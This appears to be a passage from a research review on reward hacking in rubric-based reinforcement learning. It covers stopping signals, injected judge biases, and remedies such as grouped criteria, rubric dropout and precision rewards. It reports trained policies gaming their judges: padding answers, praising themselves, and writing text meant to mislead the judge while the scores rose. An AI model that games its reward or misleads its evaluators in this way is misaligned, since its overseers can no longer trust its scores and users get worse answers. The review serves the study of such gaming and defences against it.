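### A signal for when to stop

Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising to the end, so it gave no reason to stop training. The panel's scores did give a reason, but they require three expensive models to grade every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap.

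First, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The gap is

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.3 with it, the gap is −0.5. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same answers whether or not it can see the rubric, so it has learned what the rubrics ask for. If it learns to fool the judge instead, its ordinary answers should drift away from the ones it writes when it is trying to meet the criteria.

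In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other, and well before the end in the weak-judge runs. Stopping at the gap's peak had only a small benefit, however. In the medical runs with the weak judge, it lost at most 0.13% of the reference score across the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training score was highest.

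The signal also can't detect an omission in the rubric, because it only measures how close the policy is to answers written for that rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, that gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### What the rubric left out

For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them. Errors by the training judge rarely explain this result, since the panel also found that the trained policy met the criteria better.

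The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the changes when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts from HealthBench:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
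| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges preferred the untrained model to the trained one, on 68% to 73% of prompts. GPT-5.4 rated all four runs, and its overall quality ratings fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, they fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model when no rubric was used.

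The rubric-free judges still had some criteria. They were given five qualities to rate, including conciseness, and were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A judge asked only which answer is better might have scored the trained policy higher, especially as language models tend to favour length. The judges could weigh the qualities as they saw fit, and a patient would probably agree that accuracy matters more than coverage. But the 78.4% partly reflects a prompt that warned judges about long lists with errors.

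The HealthBench comparison makes gains like those of Gunjal and colleagues harder to interpret, because it shows that a policy's rubric score can rise while its answers get slightly worse according to judges who don't see the rubrics. The policy's score rose from about 21% to 31% under the benchmark's physician-written rubrics, but the rubric-free judges chose the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts where both kinds of judging produced a majority winner.

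### How length comes back

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the loss of quality to the imbalance in the rubrics, which give presence criteria 90.2% of the weight. They had a language model sort the criteria into finer types. More than half of the weight on presence criteria went to those that require a specific statement, such as how blood volume changes in pregnancy. The other presence criteria require lists of items, topics, safety disclaimers or points of style. The few absence criteria either forbid something or require the judge to verify that the answer is correct.

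During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the gains on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the rubric score, while the losses on absence criteria subtracted only 0.2.

Answers can grow longer even if the judge doesn't favour length, because the policy doesn't have the rubric during training. It has to guess which facts the criteria will ask for, and a longer answer contains more guesses. With the rubric in its prompt, even the untrained model earned a reference score of 0.75 in medicine, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it was given them. Training had to teach it to anticipate them,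 and covering everything that might come up is an easy way to do that.

Absence criteria may also be too coarse to limit length. A rubric might have nine presence criteria and one criterion that forbids false statements, each worth one point. An extra paragraph might have a 20% chance of meeting another presence criterion and a 30% chance of containing an error. In an accurate answer, the paragraph would gain 0.2 points on average and lose 0.3, so adding it would lower the expected score. But an answer that already contains an error has lost the accuracy point, so each extra paragraph would add 0.2 points on average until the answer had met all nine presence criteria. Many medical answers were probably in this position, because before training began, answers earned only 36% of the possible credit on the criteria that required verified correctness.

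In the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see which criteria were associated with length, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. This controls for prompt difficulty, since answers to hard prompts have more errors and meet fewer criteria. Meeting presence criteria correlated with length (0.53), but meeting absence criteria did not.

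Presence criteria were also associated with more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not with a higher proportion of incorrect claims. The answers seem to contain more mistakes mainly because they contain more claims. A longer answer with the same error rate still gives a patient more false statements to act on.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Length and presence criteria both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise over the same eight checkpoints will be correlated. They also describe the smaller losses on HealthBench as consistent with its more balanced rubrics, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That can't explain the smaller losses in the rubric-free ratings, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them. Those smaller losses must come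 from the prompts and the answers to them. Answers to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the original prompts.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

In an ordinary run, a judge has many biases at once, and it is hard to tell which one a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a known bias on purpose. In their test environment, called CHERRL, the training score is

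$$\text{training score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times b$$

The clean score comes from a judge with a rubric. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. If the training score rises while the clean score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting that feature.

They tried four features: particular words or stock phrases, such as "feel free"; a warm tone with good wishes; a fixed format; and praise of the answer within the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B on each feature twice, once on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts, and once on HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the two scores had separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. Because this point depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

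| Rewarded feature | VerInstruct: first step of hacking | VerInstruct: odds ratio | HealthBench: first step of hacking | HealthBench: odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Warm tone | Never | – | 68 | 1.02 |
| Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | Never | – |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio is the feature's odds of appearing in a good answer divided by its odds of appearing in a bad one, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. If the feature appears in half of the good answers (odds of 1) and a third of the bad ones (odds of 0.5), the odds ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

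Policies found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, or at least no less common. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real quality makes such a feature more common even without the bonus, which gives the bonus more answers to reinforce. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the clean score worked against it, and the policies took more than 450 steps to exploit it. However, the feature with the highest ratio was only the third to be exploited, and there are only six cases.

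How often a feature occurs at the start must also matter. Wang and colleagues think the two unexploited features were too rare on those prompts for the policy to discover in time, and that longer training might have changed the result. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment that supports this. The damage from a flaw in the scoring depended on how much its trigger raised the score and how often the policy already produced that trigger.

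This result is unwelcome for prompt-specific criteria. A policy will probably be quickest to exploit features that accompany good answers, such as lists in how-to answers or extra detail in medical ones. Exploitation of these features is also the hardest kind for a developer to recognise as hacking.

Once hacking had begun, the rewarded feature usually spread fast. The exception was the fixed format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. Qwen3-4B was also less reliable at producing the format on request, succeeding in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference to how fast a feature spread after hacking had begun.

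The hacking lowered the policy's scores on two benchmarks. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on HealthBench prompts without an added bias, and 36.1 after training on them with a bonus for self-praise. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored 33.3 without any bonus and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers, the same self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the one without a bonus 8.5, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen the hacked policy.

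A bonus equal to half the range of the clean score is probably much larger than most natural biases, so the step counts are weak evidence of how soon hacking would begin in an ordinary run. The clean score comes from Qwen3.5-27B, which has its own biases, so it doesn't measure true quality.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

Comparing a training score with a reference score exposes hacking only if the policy's tricks fail on the reference judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the tricks worked on that judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.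 They then used each judge's scores to train policies based on three small open models for up to 1,200 steps.

Policies hacked all the judges that scored immediately, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Training scores approached the maximum of 9 while the reference score fell. With a larger judge, the reference score only peaked higher and fell later.

With the reasoning judges, the reference score also kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which counts as success by the usual test. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it consistently wrote text designed to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against these answers, but it still gave them high scores.

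A second judge, GPT-4.1, from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B, also overrated the answers. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, it preferred the small model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, which put the small model above Gemini 2.5. The small model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The training score, the reference score and the score on an outside benchmark had all risen, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers.

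Liu and colleagues also tested prompt-specific rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its scores immediately used the rubrics both during its own fine-tuning and when scoring responses to train policies. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it, where 100 is perfect agreement. Policies trained against the fine-tuned judge still hacked it.

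With its rubrics, this judge agreed with the reference slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 versus 89.3). But the reference score fell when training used this judge and rose when it used the reasoning judge, so agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict the result of training.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high reference scores only if the judges had first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Without that stage, policies hacked the judges in the usual way and the reference score fell. The imitation may have given the small judge the same weaknesses as the reference judge, so that a policy that learned to exploit one could also exploit the other. Liu and colleagues did not test a reasoning judge with rubrics, which might have done better or failed in the same way.

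### Checks against people, and repeated runs

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a scale of 0 to 100 that weights met and unmet verdicts equally, which is about as well as human graders agree with each other on similar benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

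GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, as good as the panel by this measure. The panel may therefore have been wrong when it rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had credited, so the exploitation rates of 15–28% could overstate that judge's mistakes. The rise under the weak judge is more reliable evidence, because the experts also found that judge less accurate.

The experts marked individual criteria on answers from older GPT-4 models but did not choose between whole answers, so the 78.4% preference for the untrained model comes entirely from language models. Using three judges from three companies gives some protection against one model's quirks, but less than three independent judges would, because leading models tend to make the same mistakes.

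Most of the runs were also done only once. GRPO samples answers at random, so in a second run with the same settings the policy could learn a different trick, or learn the same one at a different time. Mahmoud and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs, and their error bars cover only the choice of test prompts. The main pattern did recur across two fields and three sizes of policy, and *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar split between training and reference scores. The CHERRL results are more vulnerable to chance because each of the eight settings was tested mainly on one small policy. Chance may partly explain why that policy never exploited two of the biases.

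Gupta and Joshi raise the same concern about several central results in this literature. They add that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey use a Qwen model, and that few train a policy with more than 32 billion parameters.

More repetitions would show how reliable these patterns are, but not what causes them. Mahmoud and colleagues never varied the balance between presence and absence criteria, so their runs can't show whether a more balanced rubric would have kept the answers short.

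## Changes to criteria and scoring that reduce hacking

Raising the weight of absence criteria tests whether that balance matters. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, using weights that a language model had increased. GPT-5.4 compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric. The policy's win rate was 8.5%, compared with 3.1% for a policy trained on the original criterion weights, and its answers were almost as long (9,106 characters against 9,195). The balance of weights therefore seems to explain little of the loss.

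A heavier weight can't penalise a flaw that no criterion mentions, so another option is to add criteria. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known failures. *Rubric Dropout* points out that someone has to write these. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The win rate was 4.3%, hardly better than before. Both criteria were still part of a weighted sum, where a policy can make up for failing them by meeting others.

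### Why a weighted sum favours easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the sum itself causes much of the damage. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion $i$, and let $W$ be the total weight. With positive weights, the expected score is

$$E[r] = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\, p_i$$

Raising $p_i$ therefore raises the expected score at a constant rate of $w_i/W$, which depends on the criterion's weight but not on how hard the criterion is to meet.

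Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, including the right decision about emergency care and a reminder to give fluids. If the same amount of training could raise the chance of the right decision by 2 percentage points or the chance of the reminder by 40, the reminder would add 20 times as much to the expected score. An answer that gets the decision wrong but includes two extra reminders that the rubric rewards also outscores one that gets it right without them.

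This argument concerns what the score rewards and doesn't prove what a model will learn in training. The researchers checked it before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the score changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a specific item without explaining it added 7.3 points, while paraphrasing without changing the meaning added only 1.1. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test added 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered the score by just 0.9. If these effects are additive, deleting the most important advice and naming one unexplained item could raise an answer's score by about six points.

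### Criteria that count only together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. In medicine, these follow the stages of a consultation: ruling out emergencies, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A group adds to the score only if the answer satisfies all its criteria:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in \text{group } k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

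Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion that describes a mistake, complying means avoiding the mistake. The group's weight $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights.

If the answer's chances of meeting different criteria are independent, raising $p_i$ now raises the expected score at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

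where the product covers the other criteria in the same group. Suppose a group contains the decision about emergency care, the reason for it and the reminder about fluids. If the policy gets the decision right 20% of the time and gives the reason 50% of the time, always adding the reminder earns at most 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of the group's weight. In a weighted sum of three equal criteria, it would earn a third. The reminder becomes valuable only once the policy can do the rest.

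A language model rewrites each group as one paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail. The judge gives one verdict per paragraph. The final score is still the sum of the groups' scores, so a policy can neglect one stage of the consultation and make up for it by scoring well on another.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps and measured two things. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness uses other HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. They test whether an answer makes the right decision for this person, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with physicians' verdicts on these criteria it scored 0.62, against 0.65 for the average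 physician. Each trained row gives the average of three runs:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length (characters) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, heavier weights on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
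| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |
| Weighted sum with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy trained this way replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text. The ProRubric policy met both criteria with a reply of 5,300 characters.

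ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost, leaving the policy well below the untrained model. ProRubric also recovered only part of the loss with an 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 62.5 for appropriateness before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

Most of this recovery doesn't depend on rewriting the criteria. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points. Showing the judge the whole list and asking for one score recovered 10.7, as much as ProRubric. This method, called implicit aggregation, also gave Gunjal and colleagues their strongest results. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, so the all-or-nothing rule isn't essential either. In all of these methods, no criterion earns points by itself.

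Shen and colleagues also did better without a plain sum. They score an answer by how close its results on all the criteria are to the best in its group and how far they are from the worst. On their four benchmarks, which the training judge also graded, the policy averaged 63.0 points, compared with 59.8 when they averaged the criteria results with the same weights.

### The effect of length

Answer length alone can't explain the loss of appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. Training on one overall score raised it almost ten times as much, with answers only 9% shorter than those of the policy trained on the weighted sum.

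However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the lengths were equal. The trained policies that came closest to the untrained model's appropriateness wrote fewer than 5,000 characters on average. These policies were trained with a KL penalty, which also keeps a policy close to the untrained model in other ways, so the effect of length remains unclear.

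The researchers argue that the KL penalty helps only by preventing learning. This is mostly true of the weighted sum. With a penalty of 0.04, its appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but its coverage was only 1.8 points above its starting value. But ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01 kept a 3.9-point gain in coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness. A developer who cares about both coverage and appropriateness might reasonably prefer this policy to ProRubric without the penalty.

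The researchers also used the rubrics to select training answers instead of for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on a public set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose further, to 66.3, and the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. Choosing among six answers gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit the rubric than hundreds of reinforcement learning steps do, although the quality of the original answers may also have helped. The fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on the medical exam MedQA, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

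### Aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the preference for the untrained model to rubrics that omit important failures. The grouping experiment is evidence against this explanation, because appropriateness recovered a third of its loss with no change to the wording of the criteria.

Missing criteria still matter. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, the new criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria. Adding it to ProRubric brought the total recovery to 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of the separate gains. The two changes therefore seem to fix largely different problems.

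This criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so an improvement on that test is unsurprising. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric because of this overlap. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases where an untrained answer had failed the criterion and rated 52% of those failures unjustified.

The weight of an added criterion may matter as much as its content. This criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the number of groups. If the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added had ordinary weights in a long rubric, a policy could fail them and still score well, which might explain why they had so little effect.

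Aggregation explains less of the reward hacking outside medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used one set of general criteria to measure appropriateness in four fields. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The science criteria require things like derivations, so a policy can't meet them just by naming an item. It can still add correct material that nobody requested, which the weighted sum rewarded in all four fields.

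The rubrics in the four fields also differ in length and in how they use weights, so the researchers can't tell whether the kind of task or the kind of rubric determines how much harm the sum does.

Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had solved the problem in medicine. In comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the weighted-sum policy 65.7% of the time, but over the ProRubric policy only 33.1%. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model over the weighted-sum policy 93.6% of the time, and still chose it over the ProRubric policy 80.2% of the time. GPT-5.6-luna is probably the more independent judge, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups.

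### Ignoring part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the criteria and the weighted sum but ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO still compares them by the same standard. The final tests use the full rubric.

Criteria such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized" recur in many supposedly prompt-specific rubrics, so a policy can earn the organisation point on every prompt by writing a tidy bulleted summary. Removing criteria at random should make such a habit earn points less reliably.

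The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score peaked at 67.5% and had dropped to about 46% by step 600. By then, every science answer was hitting the length limit.

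The average reference scores over steps 400 to 600 were as follows:

| Field and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
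| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout helped in most settings and never lowered this average, but it only slowed the decline. In science, the largest policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropout made little difference to the largest policy's best checkpoint (31.5% versus 31.2%), so a developer who stopped at the peak would gain little from it. Finding the peak requires regular checks by the reference judge, which costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

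A medical policy's answers may become less appropriate even before the peak. ProRubric reports that appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of training on the weighted sum. The two studies used different judges and tests, but their results suggest that the rubric score can keep rising long after answers have become less appropriate.

It is also unclear why dropout works. Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of two points, but the standard deviation is two points for the first and one for the second. Dropout therefore makes training noisier when the advantage depends on a single criterion, but it doesn't change which answers have the larger average lead. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition,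 not an established mechanism.

The argument about generic criteria also has a weakness, because each prompt gets its own random selection. If "well-organized" appears in every rubric, a 50% dropout rate still leaves it active for about half the prompts at every step, so adding a bulleted summary remains a stable way to earn points. A more direct test would remove only the generic criteria.

The kinds of criteria that improved provide some evidence for the argument. At step 600, the largest medical policy met 44.0% of the criteria about the user's context with half the criteria dropped, and 31.3% without dropout. It met 35.9% of the communication criteria with dropout and 35.4% without. The improvement was therefore mainly in content, but this doesn't show that dropout helped by disrupting generic criteria.

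Some rubrics repeat one requirement in different words. If two copies each have a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement still counts towards the score three quarters of the time. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped or kept each group as a whole. This raised the reference score further at every policy size in both fields.

Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers doesn't seem to be a substitute. POW3R, which does this, averaged 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. Shen and colleagues also found that POW3R scored lower than their plain baseline (53.0 against 54.8), although another reweighting method scored 57.4. The criteria that best separate the answers may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

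### Rewarding only what the answer needs

A weighted sum measures coverage, which is how much of the rubric's required content appears in the answer. Ryu and colleagues also measure precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

The judge splits the answer into sentences, leaving out greetings, headings and transitions. For each criterion, the judge marks every sentence that helps to meet it, and those sentences share one point equally. If four sentences repeat the same fact about the Napoleonic Code, each gets a quarter of a point for that criterion. A sentence counts as necessary if its total points across all criteria reach a threshold the judge sets for that answer. The judge also checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

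With coverage $C$ and precision $P$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

Coverage counts for more than precision when $\beta$ is above 1, and for less when it is below 1. At $\beta = 1$, an answer with 60% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.30, while an answer with 50% coverage and 50% precision scores 0.50. Adding paragraphs raises the score only if the extra coverage makes up for the loss of precision.

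They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward and several alternatives. In the table, the win rates come from GPT-5.4's rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model, and the last column uses HealthBench prompts:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
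| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Weighted sum, criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Coverage and precision, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The abstract compares the new reward's 68.0% and 74.1% with 10.6% and 22.1% for the original reward. The 10.6% and 22.1% are for the version with criteria added during training, so the gain over the plain weighted sum is even larger. With $\beta = 1.25$, the policy reached 35.8% coverage, about the same as the weighted sum, and its answers were less than half as long. It met more of the absence criteria than the untrained model (42.9% against 40.4%), whereas training on the weighted sum lowered that figure to 37.2%.

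In science, the original answers were shorter and the gain was smaller. The win rate was 38.6% for the weighted sum and 61.5% for the new reward, and average length fell from 4,453 to 3,038 characters. On ResearchQA, another science benchmark, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but coverage fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

The reward and the rubric-free test measure similar qualities. GPT-5.4 received the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which warn against long lists with errors, so a policy trained to write short, accurate answers has an advantage. Rewarding a judge's overall preference for answers that were complete, necessary and correct gave almost the same win rate without counting sentences. The precision formula's main benefit over that simpler reward is therefore better coverage.

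Win rates also depended heavily on the judge's instructions. In one variant, the judge rewrote its criteria for precision at every step. The policy trained with this variant won 14.3% of comparisons under the original instructions and 65.2% under a different set. The policy trained with the standard precision reward won 68.0% and 84.8%, respectively.

A more basic limitation is that a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. Suppose an essay on Napoleon makes an important point about slavery in the French colonies that the rubric doesn't mention. A weighted sum would ignore the point, but the precision reward would count it as padding and lower the score. Missing criteria could therefore do more harm than they do with a weighted sum. In these experiments, however, GPT-5.4 rated the answers as safer than those of both the untrained model and the policies trained on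 coverage, even though the reward doesn't measure safety directly.

### Criteria written from the policy's current answers

Criteria written before training can't anticipate every habit that a policy will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria at each training step by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a control policy. Ryu and colleagues used the untrained model as the control, and their results are in the table above under the version with added criteria. That version achieved the highest coverage, but the policy still wrote very long answers and lost most comparisons with the untrained model. Better criteria had only a limited effect while the reward remained a weighted sum.

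Baldo and colleagues combine a trained preference reward model with penalties written during training. In their method, Dynalize, the reward model still measures quality. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for flaws that appear in the high-scoring ones. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller judge then checks every new answer against all the active penalties, and the reward becomes

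$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

The method removes a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, a reward model based on psychologists' judgments supplied the score. MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations, rated the policy from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the reward model came from human preferences between stories, and the benchmark score ran from 0 to 100:

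| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Unlike dropout in medicine, the penalties clearly raised the best score as well as reducing the later decline. The reward model's own score was higher without the penalties in both tasks, so it did not show that quality was falling.

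Without penalties, some habits spread to most answers. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the model's private reasoning texts that mentioned the online forum the writing prompts came from also rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model never scored those texts.

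Prompt-specific criteria are badly suited to finding habits such as beginning every reply with "Okay". A single reply that begins this way is fine, so a judge that scores one answer against criteria for one prompt has no basis for lowering its score. The habit shows only when someone compares many answers. The penalties in Dynalize, by contrast, apply to every prompt.

The method can respond to a habit only after it has appeared. Replies opening with "Okay" became more common, just as they had without penalties, until GLM 5.2 wrote a penalty that explicitly covered them. The method also depends on what GLM 5.2 treats as a flaw. One penalty targets replies that spend three or more sentences repeating the client's words before asking a question. Some counsellors might do this deliberately, and the psychologists may have preferred it for good reason.

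GLM 5.2 also served as the benchmark judge, so a policy could score well by avoiding whatever that model marks down. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models regrade the counselling conversations. The final scores rose from 3.54 to 4.06 with one judge and from 3.36 to 4.06 with the other. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for creative writing.

They also tested whether they could use the list of flaws to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which a high-scoring answer without any of the flaws beat an answer with at least one, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell. Correcting the known biases in advance did not stop the new policy from exploiting others, and most of its flaws were different from those seen before.

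### Costs and combinations

These methods add different amounts of work:

| Change | Before training | During training |
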